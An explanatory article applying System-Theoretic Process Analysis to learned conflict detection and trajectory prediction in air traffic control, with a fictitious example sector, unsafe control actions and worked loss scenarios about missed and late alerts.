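# Unsafe advisories from learned conflict detection and trajectory prediction in air traffic control

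## How conflicts are predicted in air traffic control, and how the hazards are analysed

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving. Controllers follow each flight on a display of radar and flight-plan data and instruct pilots, by radio or data link, to climb, descend, turn or change speed. They must keep any two aircraft apart by at least one of two distances, called the separation minima. In en-route radar airspace these are typically 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, so two airliners may cross over the same point if they are 1,000 feet apart in height. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minima. A conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody intervenes. Much of a controller's skill is in finding conflicts early enough to resolve them with a small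 change to a flight's path or speed.

A trajectory predictor estimates where an aircraft will be, at what height and when. A conflict probe, also called medium-term conflict detection, warns the controller of conflicts several minutes ahead. Conventional tools compute their predictions from explicit rules and aircraft-performance tables. Researchers have more recently built learned tools, which are fitted to past traffic data. A learned tool may match real traffic more closely than any table does, but it may also warn late or not at all, warn so often that controllers discount it, or lose accuracy unnoticed as traffic changes.

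### The layers of protection

Hours before a flight reaches a busy area, traffic managers limit how many aircraft will enter it. This keeps controllers' workload manageable but does not keep any particular pair of aircraft apart. Separation begins in the sector, a block of airspace managed by one small team, usually a planning controller and a tactical controller.

The planning controller reviews flights that have not yet entered the sector and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the heights at which they will enter and leave. The conflict probe mainly supports this work. Its look-ahead time, or how far ahead it predicts, may reach about twenty minutes. At that range, changing a flight's entry height often removes the conflict before anyone has to speak to a pilot.

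The tactical controller talks to the crews and assigns headings, heights and speeds to resolve any conflicts left after planning. Detection at this stage depends heavily on the controller scanning the display, though some centres add tools with a shorter look-ahead time.

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) is a ground-based safety net that warns the controller of a possible loss of separation, typically within about the next two minutes. In its simplest form, it extends each radar track in a straight line and checks whether the aircraft would come too close. For example, two aircraft flying head-on at the same height, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they are 35 nautical miles apart two minutes before they breach the 5-nautical-mile minimum. In those two minutes, the controller has to notice the alert, choose a manoeuvre and transmit it, and the crew has to read it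 back and turn or climb.

Airborne collision avoidance is the last safeguard and operates independently of the controller. Equipment on each aircraft interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and issues an advisory to climb or descend some 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Crews follow this advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

These layers are less independent than they appear. The probe and STCA use much the same surveillance data, and planning, tactical control and STCA all depend on the attention of one or two people. An analyst who multiplied the layers' failure rates together, as if they failed independently, would underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

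### From radar data to a warning

A conventional probe first collects each aircraft's position and height from surveillance data, which the common Mode S radar refreshes every six seconds. It takes the route and aircraft type from the flight plan, and the issued clearances from what controllers enter. If a controller clears a flight to a new height but does not enter it, the probe keeps using the old height.

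The trajectory predictor then extends every flight along its route. In level cruise this is mostly a matter of speed and wind. Climbs and descents are harder. A widely used conventional model is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which represents each aircraft type by its thrust, drag and typical speeds. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, give its equation for the rate of climb or descent. Without the correction for air temperature it reads:

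$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T_{HR} - D)\,V_{TAS}}{m\,g_0}\, f(M)$$

Here $h$ is height, $T_{HR}$ thrust, $D$ drag, $V_{TAS}$ true airspeed (speed through the surrounding air), $m$ the aircraft's mass and $g_0$ gravitational acceleration. The factor $f(M)$, which depends on the Mach number, determines how the surplus power is divided between gaining height and gaining speed. The weak point is $m$, because controllers and their software do not have the aircraft's weight on the day. They also do not have the performance settings the crew has chosen, so the model must use generic values for both.

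Suppose the model predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft is 10% heavier than assumed. With everything else equal, the equation gives about 1,820 feet a minute. After five and a half minutes, well within a probe's look-ahead time, the aircraft is 1,000 feet below its predicted height, which is the entire vertical separation minimum. The real gap would be wider because a heavier aircraft also has more drag.

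Once every flight has a predicted trajectory, the probe compares the trajectories in pairs. Forty aircraft make 780 pairs, but a coarse filter can discard most of them because the two aircraft are far apart. For the rest, the probe steps through the look-ahead time and checks whether the predicted horizontal and vertical distances both fall below set values at the same moment.

Those set values are the threshold, and designers rarely place it exactly at the minima. Because predictions can be wrong, they put a margin around each trajectory, and the system warns the controller when the margins meet. A wide margin reduces missed alerts, in which the controller gets no warning of a conflict, and late alerts, in which the warning leaves too little time for the controller's normal response. But it also produces more false alerts, which warn of a loss of separation that would not have happened even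 without intervention, and more nuisance alerts, which call for no action by the controller whether or not the prediction is right. For example, a correct warning about two aircraft that the controller has already arranged to separate is a nuisance alert but not a false one. No threshold eliminates all four problems, and only better predictions reduce missed and false alerts together. This is the main argument for learned prediction.

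In the last stage, the probe lists or highlights the pair on a display, usually with the predicted time and the smallest predicted distance. A conventional probe typically shows one prediction per pair and does not indicate how far off it might be.

### Where learning enters

Developers can bring learning into this chain at the trajectory predictor and leave the comparison, threshold and display as they were. Pepper and Xuereb Conti, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Thomas, of NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, took this course for climbs and descents. They replaced the BADA equation with a much simpler rule that carries an aircraft from one radar return to the next:

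$$x^{(t+1)} = \Phi_A\, x^{(t)} + \Phi_B$$

The state $x$ contains only height and true airspeed, and the two matrices together contain six numbers. For each past flight, an optimisation routine searched for the six numbers that best reproduced the recorded heights and speeds. Doing this for many flights of one aircraft type produced a collection of small models, some typical of heavy aircraft that climb slowly and others of light aircraft that climb fast.

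When a new flight begins to climb, the method draws a sample of models from the collection and runs each one forward. As radar returns come in, a statistical procedure called a particle filter gives more weight to the models that match them. The prediction therefore adapts to the individual aircraft without needing its mass as an input. The method produces a spread of possible trajectories, from which a probe could in principle compute how likely two aircraft are to come too close.

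Pepper and colleagues tested their method on flights that were not used to fit it. They report that its estimates were 46.3% better than the best competing method's for the time to the top of climb, and 64.7% better for the time to the bottom of descent. The competing methods included BADA and Kalman filtering, a standard tracking technique. These large gains in average accuracy do not show that a probe built on the method would miss fewer conflicts, because missed alerts come from the worst predictions.

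A preliminary test in the same work measured how closely the simple rule could imitate BADA for eight aircraft types. In the lower part of the climb, the typical height error was 31 feet for an Airbus A320 and 1,362 feet for a Dash 8 turboprop. The mean over all eight types was 237 feet, so the mean alone does not reveal the Dash 8's much larger error. In the lower part of the descent, the typical error for a Pilatus PC-12 was 1,520 feet. The Dash 8 and PC-12 errors both exceed the vertical minimum. Pepper and colleagues attribute the PC-12 error to an abrupt change in that type's thrust profile in BADA, at around 23,000 feet, which a single linear rule cannot follow. All these errors are in imitating BADA, not in predicting real flights.

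Developers can also use learning to judge directly whether two aircraft will come too close. They skip the predicted trajectories and train a classifier, an algorithm that sorts cases into classes. It takes the two aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and vertical rates and returns a class (too close or not), a probability, or an estimate of the smallest distance they will reach. Researchers have tested a learned conflict detector of this kind on Zurich airspace. The approach can pick up regularities that no one has written into a rule, such as the way flights on two particular routes tend to converge. However, a pure classifier gives controllers and engineers no predicted paths to examine. When a probe with a trajectory predictor gives an odd warning, they can look at the two paths and see which one is wrong.

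Both approaches learn from past traffic that controllers have already separated, so the data contain very few losses of separation, and controllers' interventions altered many of the climbs and descents. Pepper and colleagues note that instructions to reach a height by a certain point often shape descents. A model fitted to such data therefore reflects controllers' habits as well as the physics of the aircraft. An engineer can usually trace an error in a conventional tool to a rule or a table entry, but an error in a learned tool may come from the selection of flights in its training data.

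### What is in use in late 2026

Conflict detection in operational systems already relies on conventional trajectory prediction. Learned tools for the controllers who separate aircraft are at an earlier stage. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Big data contributes to more precise trajectory prediction* describes improved conflict detection for planning and tactical controllers, which uses machine learning along with the climb and descent speeds that aircraft transmit to the ground. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, lists this as a candidate solution, meaning it is still under development. The benefits it names are capacity, environmental impact and predictability.

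Britain's Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is also research, but its aims are more ambitious. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts are developing AI agents that learn from historical traffic in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace, and that could in future advise controllers. Unlike a conflict probe, such an agent would propose what to do about a conflict as well as find it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a way to test the agents against the Basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers.

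The agents failed their first such test. In an account published in 2025 by CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, the team attributed the failure to processing power, not to the agent's method or logic. The team's remedy was to make the code run more smoothly in real time. That explanation may well be right, but the distinction matters less for safety, because sound advice that arrives too late can be as dangerous as bad advice. Aerospace America reported a plan for a further experiment in 2026, in which an agent would receive real-time information on live traffic. The part of Bluebird now in everyday service is its simulation, a digital twin that NATS uses to assess people who apply to become controllers.

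The most visible deployment of AI in the field is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) SMART system, which helps plan traffic flow rather than detect conflicts between aircraft. The FAA launched it on 21 September 2026 around the three large airports of the Washington area. The agency's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description from before the launch, presents it as a planning layer beside existing systems and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built the software, likewise says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that its users are traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole. The FAA writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", but these are clashes between schedules, weather and capacity rather than predicted losses of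 separation between two aircraft. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the system's purpose as reducing delays and cancellations, not improving safety.

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse the data and send proposed changes to the national command centre, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or decline them. The published results concern efficiency, with SMART having helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight,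 including a planned 90-day evaluation period. The nationwide announcement came 50 days after the launch and, according to AVweb, did not address their questions about testing and training.

SMART therefore provides no evidence on how well learned conflict probes work. But it could affect them indirectly, because rerouting flights changes the traffic that any learned tool used later analyses.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

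A learned conflict probe has no long operating record from which to count failures, so an analyst has to reason from its design and its place in the controllers' work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for doing this. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, not only of component failure. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast it with older techniques such as fault tree analysis, which divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail and combine the results. This calculation assumes that components fail at random and largely independently of one another, but software and people do not fail that way.

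In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft landed on a very wet runway. To prevent pilots from deploying the thrust reversers in the air, the software released them only when signals such as wheel load and rotation indicated a landing. The wheels hydroplaned, so the software did not receive the signals, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway without reverse thrust. No component needed to break. A learned probe may well miss a conflict in a similar way, when the computers run and the code works as built but the training data did not cover the situation.

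Leveson, who originated STPA, reports that in every comparison it found all the causes that older techniques found, and many more, at lower cost. The handbook cites workshop presentations for this and gives no figures, so the claim calls for some caution. STPA deliberately considers the worst case. It identifies ways control can become unsafe but does not estimate how often they will occur, so the rates of missed and false alerts have to be measured.

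An analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is something the people concerned find unacceptable, such as death or injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In air traffic control, the loss is death or injury in a mid-air collision, and the hazard is that two aircraft are closer than the separation minima. A "loss of separation" is therefore a hazard in STPA, not a loss. Negating the hazard gives the constraint that aircraft must keep the minima. A second constraint is that if they don't, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. STCA and airborne collision avoidance both help meet this second constraint.

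The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom, with commands running downwards and feedback upwards. In air traffic control, the controller instructs the flight crew, the crew flies the aircraft, and radar returns and radio read-backs give the controller feedback. Each controller in the diagram, human or machine, acts on a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. A tactical controller's process model is a mental picture of where the traffic is and where it is going. The analyst does not assume that anyone obeys, or that feedback is correct or arrives on time.

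Once the structure is in place, the analyst examines every command for ways it could become an unsafe control action, which is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context because it is given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For example, the tactical controller does not instruct either aircraft to change height while the two are in conflict. The context must describe the actual situation, in this case that the aircraft are in conflict. The controller's belief that they are clear of each other would be a cause, which the analyst considers in the next stage. Leveson and Thomas also insist that an unsafe control action stay on the list even if there is a safeguard elsewhere, because in the worst case the safeguard will not work. The analysis therefore has to include a controller's omission, and any contribution from a probe, even though STCA exists.

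Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which describe what could cause an unsafe control action or cause a safe one not to be carried out. In one unsafe control action, the controller gives no instruction because the probe showed no alert, its trajectory predictor having assumed a faster climb than a heavily loaded aircraft could manage. In a scenario where a safe action is not carried out, the controller sees the conflict in time and tells one crew to descend, but another transmission on the same frequency drowns out the call.

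## Setting up the analysis of a learned conflict probe

In STPA, an analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, and lists the unsafe control actions before looking for loss scenarios. As of late 2026, a short search of preprints and the open web found no published STPA of a learned conflict probe, though a developer or air traffic provider may hold one privately. The analysis here is therefore an illustration, and the sector and all its numbers are fictitious.

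The nearest published work concerns the trajectory predictor. Krastev (2021), in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, drafted a safety support case (a documented safety argument) for machine-learned climb and descent rates at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists a similar application among the use cases in its concept paper on machine learning. SafeOPS (2022), a European research project, studied an AI tool to support controllers when a crew breaks off a landing. The most useful precedent for a tool that warns of conflicts between pairs of aircraft is about 25 years old and concerns a conventional tool.

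### The MIT and EUROCONTROL analysis of a conventional probe

Around 2000, EUROCONTROL was developing a conflict probe called Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD). Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it to try out ways of building safety into a design from the start, which led to two master's theses. *A Safety-Centered Approach to Developing New Air Traffic Management Tools* (Galouzeau de Villepin, 2001) presents a hazard analysis and the requirements derived from it. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002) focuses on dividing the work between controllers and the tool. Both theses predate STPA and rely on fault trees.

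Galouzeau de Villepin selected three hazards as relevant to MTCD: two controlled aircraft violate the separation minima, an aircraft enters restricted airspace without authorisation, or an aircraft gets too close to a fixed obstacle. Daouk defines the third as a descent below the standard minimum flight level, which is narrower but closer to what MTCD checked. All three also apply to a learned tool, because they concern what happens to the aircraft and would be just as dangerous whatever software the controller had.

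A fault tree starts from a hazard and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. Galouzeau de Villepin drew a tree for the first hazard only, with four branches: controllers find the conflict with MTCD but give a poor instruction or none; controllers do not find the conflict; the pilot does not follow the instruction; or controllers find the conflict without MTCD and then act wrongly.

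Failures of the tool appear mainly in the branch where nobody finds the conflict. An AND near the top of this branch means that controllers must both overlook the conflict on their radar and flight data and fail to find it with MTCD. The causes listed under the second condition include a separation setting that is too low, a calculation slowed by heavy traffic, a conflict that the controller has hidden by accident, and a frozen screen.

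An analyst who assigns probabilities to the inputs of an AND gate will usually multiply them. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller working unaided overlooks one conflict in 100 and the probe misses one in 20. If the two failures were independent, one conflict in 2,000 would go unnoticed. But if controllers who have grown used to the probe overlook one in ten of the conflicts it fails to list, one in 200 would go unnoticed. Galouzeau de Villepin assigned no probabilities in his tree, but he recognized that the two failures were connected. He required training to assess whether controllers could still find conflicts unaided long after MTCD's introduction, because they would naturally come to rely on it.

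Fleming, Leveson and Placke (2013), in *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures*, later criticised fault trees for this assumption of independence. They applied STPA to the In-Trail Procedure, which lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through the altitude of another on the same track with less than the normal separation. The crew of the manoeuvring aircraft checks the distance with onboard equipment. The official fault trees treated the crew and air traffic control as independent, although each can influence the other. The STPA produced 19 safety requirements that the official documents lacked. One important omission was a plan for the other aircraft departing from its expected speed or path, which the official analysis had assumed would not happen. STPA's own developers made this comparison, and the number of extra requirements does not measure how much risk they remove. The omission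 is still relevant here because a learned probe also depends on aircraft behaving much as they have before.

For a learned tool, the biggest gap in the MTCD tree is at the bottom of the branch about undetected conflicts. One cause listed there is that MTCD works from inaccurate trajectories, but Galouzeau de Villepin attaches no requirement to it, because a separate flight-data system supplied the trajectories and they lay outside the tool he was specifying. His accuracy requirements also exclude errors in the input. MTCD had to calculate times to within 1 second, positions to within 0.1 nautical miles and heights to within 50 feet, but these tolerances covered only its own rounding and approximation. In a probe with a learned trajectory predictor, the trajectories are the learned part, so the analysis has to start with inaccurate trajectories, where the MTCD analysis ended.

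EUROCONTROL's detection targets for MTCD also need more work before anyone applies them to a learned tool. The tool had to detect at least 95% of category 1 conflicts, meaning situations that would almost certainly become real conflicts unless a controller acted. The target was 80% for category 2, where a real conflict was only likely but the result would probably be severe. Unwanted warnings could make up no more than 10% of the total. Galouzeau de Villepin objected that "almost certainly" was too vague and that the 95% figure had no stated reason. A percentage target also does not limit which conflicts the tool misses. If a sector had 40 category 1 conflicts a day, the tool could miss two every day and still meet the target, even if all the misses involved the same aircraft type on the same route. That pattern is quite plausible for a model that saw few such flights in training.

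Other requirements on the tool also apply to a learned probe but are too weak on their own. MTCD had to warn the controller and the supervisor if its conflict data were missing or corrupt, and to report a failure if a calculation took more than 800 milliseconds. A learned model can pass both checks when given unfamiliar traffic, because its predictions still arrive complete and on time. Daouk's checklist of contributing factors is also too weak, because it lists MTCD only as adequate or inadequate, and a learned probe may be adequate for cruising airliners and inadequate for climbing turboprops at the same time.

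A warning can come late even when the prediction is perfect. In MTCD, the supervisor could set the maximum time before a loss of separation at which a conflict would appear on the display. With a setting of ten minutes, a conflict that MTCD had found 15 minutes ahead would stay hidden for five minutes. This reduces clutter on a busy controller's display, but an analyst who examined only the model would miss the delay.

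The requirements on people need the least change. The planning controller must tell the tactical controller about a conflict early enough to resolve it. If MTCD and the short-term safety net disagree about the next two minutes, controllers must follow the safety net. They must also disregard MTCD's conflict data when a separate monitoring tool shows that an aircraft has left its predicted path. Daouk forbids the use of MTCD in an emergency, because trajectory prediction fails when aircraft behave unpredictably. These rules also suit a learned tool, but they help only when someone can see that something unusual is happening.

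The two theses differ on what a controller should do when MTCD raises too many false alerts. Galouzeau de Villepin tells controllers to ignore its data and lets only the supervisor switch it off, whereas Daouk tells the controller to turn it off. If everyone ignores the tool, its alerts still fill the display and the true ones go unread. But if one controller switches it off alone, the two people running the sector may work from different information without realising it. The example below gives the decision to the supervisor, who acts on controllers' reports.

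### The example sector, its losses and its hazards

The fictitious sector extends from 25,000 to 37,000 feet. Airliners cross it from east to west in level cruise, while departures from an airport to the south climb through the same altitudes. A restricted military area lies along its eastern edge. One planning controller and one tactical controller run the sector, and a supervisor oversees it and several other sectors.

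Its learned probe has a trajectory predictor fitted to two years of recorded traffic. The probe looks 20 minutes ahead and recalculates at every radar return. It estimates the probability of a loss of separation for each pair of aircraft. When that probability passes a threshold, the probe lists the pair on both controllers' displays, with the time and the smallest predicted distance. A conventional probe remains installed as an alternative, and STCA runs separately.

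The analysis considers two losses:

- **L-1:** death or injury.
- **L-2:** destruction of an aircraft or damage to it.

It leaves out delay and wasted fuel, although an airline might well want to include them. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to record any such exclusion. Because of this one, an unnecessary instruction that only wastes fuel will not count as unsafe later in the analysis.

Two hazards can lead to either loss:

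- **H-1:** two controlled aircraft are closer than the separation minima.
- **H-2:** a controlled aircraft enters the restricted area without authorisation.

The list omits the third hazard in the MIT theses because the sector's floor is far above any terrain. It also omits "The probe gives no warning", which names a component and is only one possible cause of H-1. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the hazards because focusing early on one component makes it easy to overlook the others.

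### Who controls whom

The next step is to describe the control structure. The table below lists what each party in the example can command and what information it works from.

| Party | Commands | Information it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Choose the training data, retrain the model, set the warning threshold, release new versions | Recorded traffic, test results, controllers' reports |
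| Supervisor | Assign staff, split or merge sectors, choose the learned or the conventional probe | Traffic forecasts, tool status, controllers' reports |
| Planning controller | Agree entry and exit heights with neighbouring sectors, hand conflicts to the tactical controller | Flight plans, radar display, probe warnings |
| Tactical controller | Assign headings, heights and speeds to crews | Radar display, crews' read-backs, probe warnings, STCA alerts |
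| Flight crew | Steer, climb, descend and change speed | Instruments, controller's instructions, airborne collision avoidance advisories |
| Learned probe | None; it sends warnings to both controllers | Radar returns, flight plans, clearances that controllers enter |
| STCA | None; it sends alerts to the tactical controller | Radar returns |

The engineers who train the probe belong in the control structure, even though they may work in another building and change the model only a few times a year. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of earlier analyses, found that most studies modelled only a system's operation after deployment. That may be good enough for a conventional tool with fixed rules, but it leaves out the engineers whose choice of training flights determines which conflicts a learned probe will find.

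Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing a control structure can expose flaws, and this one has at least two. One is that both controllers see the same list of warnings, so each may assume that the other is dealing with a pair of aircraft. Galouzeau de Villepin's fault tree includes a similar confusion, in which a tactical controller gives no instruction because he does not know the conflict is his to resolve.

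The engineers' information is also incomplete. When the probe misses a conflict and the tactical controller spots it in time, the recording shows two aircraft passing at a safe distance. Unless the controller reports the miss, neither the engineers nor the supervisor learns of it. The probe's worst failures could therefore look like uneventful traffic in the data engineers use to check and retrain it.

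### Why a warning counts as feedback

The main modelling choice is to treat the probe's warnings as feedback that shapes the controller's picture of the traffic, and to assign every unsafe control action to a person. The analysis does this because the probe puts pairs of flights on a list but issues no clearances, and a controller decides what to do about each pair.

Leveson and Thomas support this interpretation. In their account, control involves making decisions to reach a goal, usually with authority over whatever lies below. The probe has no authority over anyone. Being able to trigger a response is not enough to count as control. A high temperature reading may lead a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback.

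Other analysts treat warnings differently. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine learning, gives the example of pilots who check distances unreliably. It adds an automated warning system as the remedy, counts that system as another controller, and has the analyst repeat the whole process with the new structure. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists unsafe feedback together with unsafe commands, so "the probe warns too late" could be an entry of its own. Such entries are useful to the probe's engineers because they describe the engineers' own product. But they treat the warning separately from the air traffic controllers who read it, and a missed alert leads to a loss of separation only if the controllers overlook the conflict too.

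The disagreement usually changes little. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who mistakenly classifies a command as feedback will still examine it in the next step, when looking for missing or delayed feedback. The classification would matter more for a tool that sent instructions to crews itself, because that tool would be a controller and the analyst would need to identify its unsafe control actions.

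### The unsafe control actions

The table below lists eight unsafe control actions (UCAs) for the example sector. The last column shows the warning behaviour that could contribute to each. Every UCA except UCA-2 could also happen with a perfect probe, for example because a controller is distracted.

| No. | Form | Unsafe control action | Context | Hazard | Warning behaviour that could lead to it |
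|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Withheld | Tactical controller gives neither crew a new heading, height or speed | The two aircraft are in conflict | H-1 | Missed alert, or a true warning that the controller discounts after many nuisance alerts |
| UCA-2 | Withheld | Supervisor does not order reversion to the conventional probe | The learned probe is missing conflicts that the conventional one would show | H-1 | Missed alerts that nobody reports |
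| UCA-3 | Given | Planning controller agrees an entry height for a flight | Another flight will cross its route at that height at the same time | H-1 | Missed alert |
| UCA-4 | Given | Tactical controller turns an aircraft | The new heading leads towards a third aircraft or into the restricted area | H-1, H-2 | False alert |
| UCA-5 | Given, but too weak | Tactical controller turns an aircraft by a few degrees | The pair will still pass within 5 nautical miles at the same height | H-1 | Timely warning that overstates the passing distance |
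| UCA-6 | Mistimed | Tactical controller tells a crew to descend | Too little time remains to gain 1,000 feet of vertical separation | H-1 | Late alert |
| UCA-7 | Applied too long | Tactical controller keeps an aircraft on an avoiding heading | The other aircraft has passed and the heading now leads into the restricted area | H-2 | Nuisance alert that stays on the list after the danger has gone |
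| UCA-8 | Applied too briefly | Tactical controller ends an avoiding heading and lets the aircraft rejoin its route | The other aircraft has not yet passed | H-1 | Missed alert, because the warning disappears too soon |

Missed alerts contribute to half of these actions, because controllers also act on an empty list. A planning controller who sees no warning, for example, may conclude that an entry height is free. False alerts appear only in UCA-4. Turning an aircraft unnecessarily usually wastes a little fuel, which the analysis excludes, and is unsafe only when the new heading creates a hazard.

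In UCA-5, the probe warns of a real conflict in time but gives wrong information about it, so the error is not a missed, late, false or nuisance alert. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height on parallel tracks. The probe warns in good time but shows that they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, when the true distance is 1. The controller turns one aircraft 5 degrees away from the other, and it flies 40 nautical miles before they pass, which adds about 3.5 nautical miles to the distance between them. By the probe's figures they will now pass 6.5 nautical miles apart, well outside the minimum, but the real distance is 4.5. The aircraft will still lose separation unless someone widens the turn, yet an analyst who checked only whether the probe had warned would record a success.

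The context of UCA-6 needs a number before anyone can test a probe against it. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one begins to descend at 1,500 feet a minute 30 seconds after the controller starts speaking. It takes another 40 seconds to lose 1,000 feet, so an instruction is too late if the controller starts giving it less than 70 seconds before the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. The warning has to come earlier still, to give the controller time to notice it, check the surrounding traffic and choose a manoeuvre.

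UCA-2 is hard to prevent because the supervisor, who can order reversion, depends on controllers' reports, and controllers can report a missed alert only if they have found the conflict themselves.

The engineers can also issue unsafe commands, for example by releasing a retrained model that misses more of this sector's conflicts than the version it replaces. The table omits such actions because the order of cause and effect is reversed. The release causes the missed alerts, possibly in every sector that uses the model.

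## Tracing missed and late alerts to their causes

Five of the eight unsafe control actions in the example sector can result from a missed or late alert. Each loss scenario below (LS-1 to LS-7) traces a cause in the data, the model or the settings to something a controller does or fails to do. The sector, scenarios and worked calculations are illustrative, but findings about real systems are cited to their sources.

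### A climb slower than the model expects

Aircraft B is level at 35,000 feet, which controllers call flight level 350 or FL350. Aircraft A has just begun to climb from FL310 to FL390. Their tracks cross at right angles, both fly at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute), and both are 4 minutes from the crossing point. After $t$ minutes, the horizontal distance between them in nautical miles is

$$d(t) = 8\sqrt{2}\,|4 - t|$$

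This is less than 5 between 3.56 and 4.44 minutes. If A climbs at $r$ feet a minute, it is within 1,000 feet of B's height while $rt$ is between 3,000 and 5,000. The two periods overlap only if

$$\frac{3000}{4.44} < r < \frac{5000}{3.56}$$

so climb rates between about 675 and 1,405 feet a minute produce a conflict. A faster climb takes A safely over B, and a slower one keeps it safely below.

The probe's trajectory predictor assumes that A climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, the typical rate for its type in the training data, but A climbs at 1,100. At each radar return, the predictor corrects A's height but keeps the assumed rate. When the climb begins, it predicts that A will be at about 38,100 feet, well above B, by the time the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. This prediction drops by 900 feet each minute because A climbs more slowly than assumed. After 141 seconds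 it reaches 36,000 feet, only 1,000 feet above B, and the probe warns the controller. The aircraft lose separation at 213 seconds, so the controller gets about 72 seconds' warning. With the correct climb rate, the controller would have had 213 seconds.

Suppose an aircraft responds 30 seconds after the controller starts speaking, as in the earlier example. The simplest remedy is to stop A's climb at FL340, 1,000 feet below B. A passes that height at 164 seconds, so the controller would have to start speaking by 134 seconds, seven seconds before the warning appears. If the controller starts later than that, A has to go back down. At a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the controller must start speaking by 162 seconds. That leaves 21 seconds after the warning appears to notice it, check the other traffic and decide. This calculation ignores the time a climbing airliner needs to start descending.

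- **LS-1 (UCA-6):** The tactical controller is talking to another crew when the warning appears and tells A to descend 30 seconds later, which is too late. The warning came late because A was heavy and its crew had chosen a slow climb, but the predictor assumed the usual rate for the type.

Extrapolating A's observed climb rate over the next 120 seconds is much simpler and reveals the conflict at 93 seconds, 48 seconds before the learned probe does. This leaves the controller 40 seconds to start the instruction to stop at FL340. STCA in its simplest form works this way, so the safety net would alert the controller before the probe, which is supposed to give several minutes' notice. But extrapolation cannot replace the probe, because it shows no conflict before A starts to climb, when the observed rate is zero. It could also give a false alert if A had clearance only to FL340, by extending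 the climb past that level.

Pepper and colleagues compared such methods with their own adaptive predictor on UK radar data from September 2019. The table shows the average error in the predicted time to the top of climb or bottom of descent.

| Method | Error in climb (seconds) | Error in descent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BADA, calculated once at the start | 95.6 | 112.2 |
| BADA, restarted from each new height | 12.7 | 9.9 |
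| Extrapolation of the observed rate | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Learned adaptive predictor | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Restarted BADA has the same weakness as the predictor in the encounter, because it corrects the height without adjusting to the individual aircraft's performance. The errors for BADA calculated once are not comparable with the others, which are averages over all radar updates, including those just before the aircraft levels off. The adaptive predictor is the most accurate on average in both phases. The 64.7% improvement reported for descents is relative to extrapolation. Restarted BADA was more accurate than extrapolation in descent, and the improvement over it is about 34%.

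The adaptive predictor also predicted the top of climb less accurately than extrapolation for the Boeing 787-10 and the Pilatus PC-12, which were rare in its training data. It had only 61 training climbs for the 787-10 and 121 for the PC-12, compared with 16,931 for the Boeing 737-800.

Real climbs vary considerably, even among aircraft of one common type. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, compared BADA with 50 recorded climbs of the Boeing 737-800. The recorded times to reach FL300 had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds, while the BADA climb took 499 seconds. A learned model given information such as the forecast weather and the airline made forecasts that were 20% better across six measures than those of a model without this information. Some of the variation is therefore predictable from data already available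 on the ground.

They kept only stretches of climb at 500 feet a minute or more, the legal minimum in UK airspace, and rejected generated climbs below this rate. This keeps the generated trajectories plausible, but it may also remove climbs that lead to conflicts. If A and B were 8 minutes from the crossing instead of 4, climb rates between about 355 and 660 feet a minute would produce the conflict, and the filter would exclude nearly half of that range. An analyst should ask of any learned predictor whether its data preparation removed such cases.

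A better average can hide cases where a learned model does worse. *A Probabilistic Model for Aircraft in Climb* (Pepper, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 591 climbs by one airline and one aircraft type, without data on mass, weather or performance settings. On 45 further climbs, its mean prediction was 21% more accurate than BADA's. But among eight test flights picked to show a range of results, BADA better predicted when three of them would reach the target height. Over all 45 climbs, BADA's average height error at the end of the climb was slightly smaller. For a conflict probe, that height error may matter more than the overall gain in accuracy.

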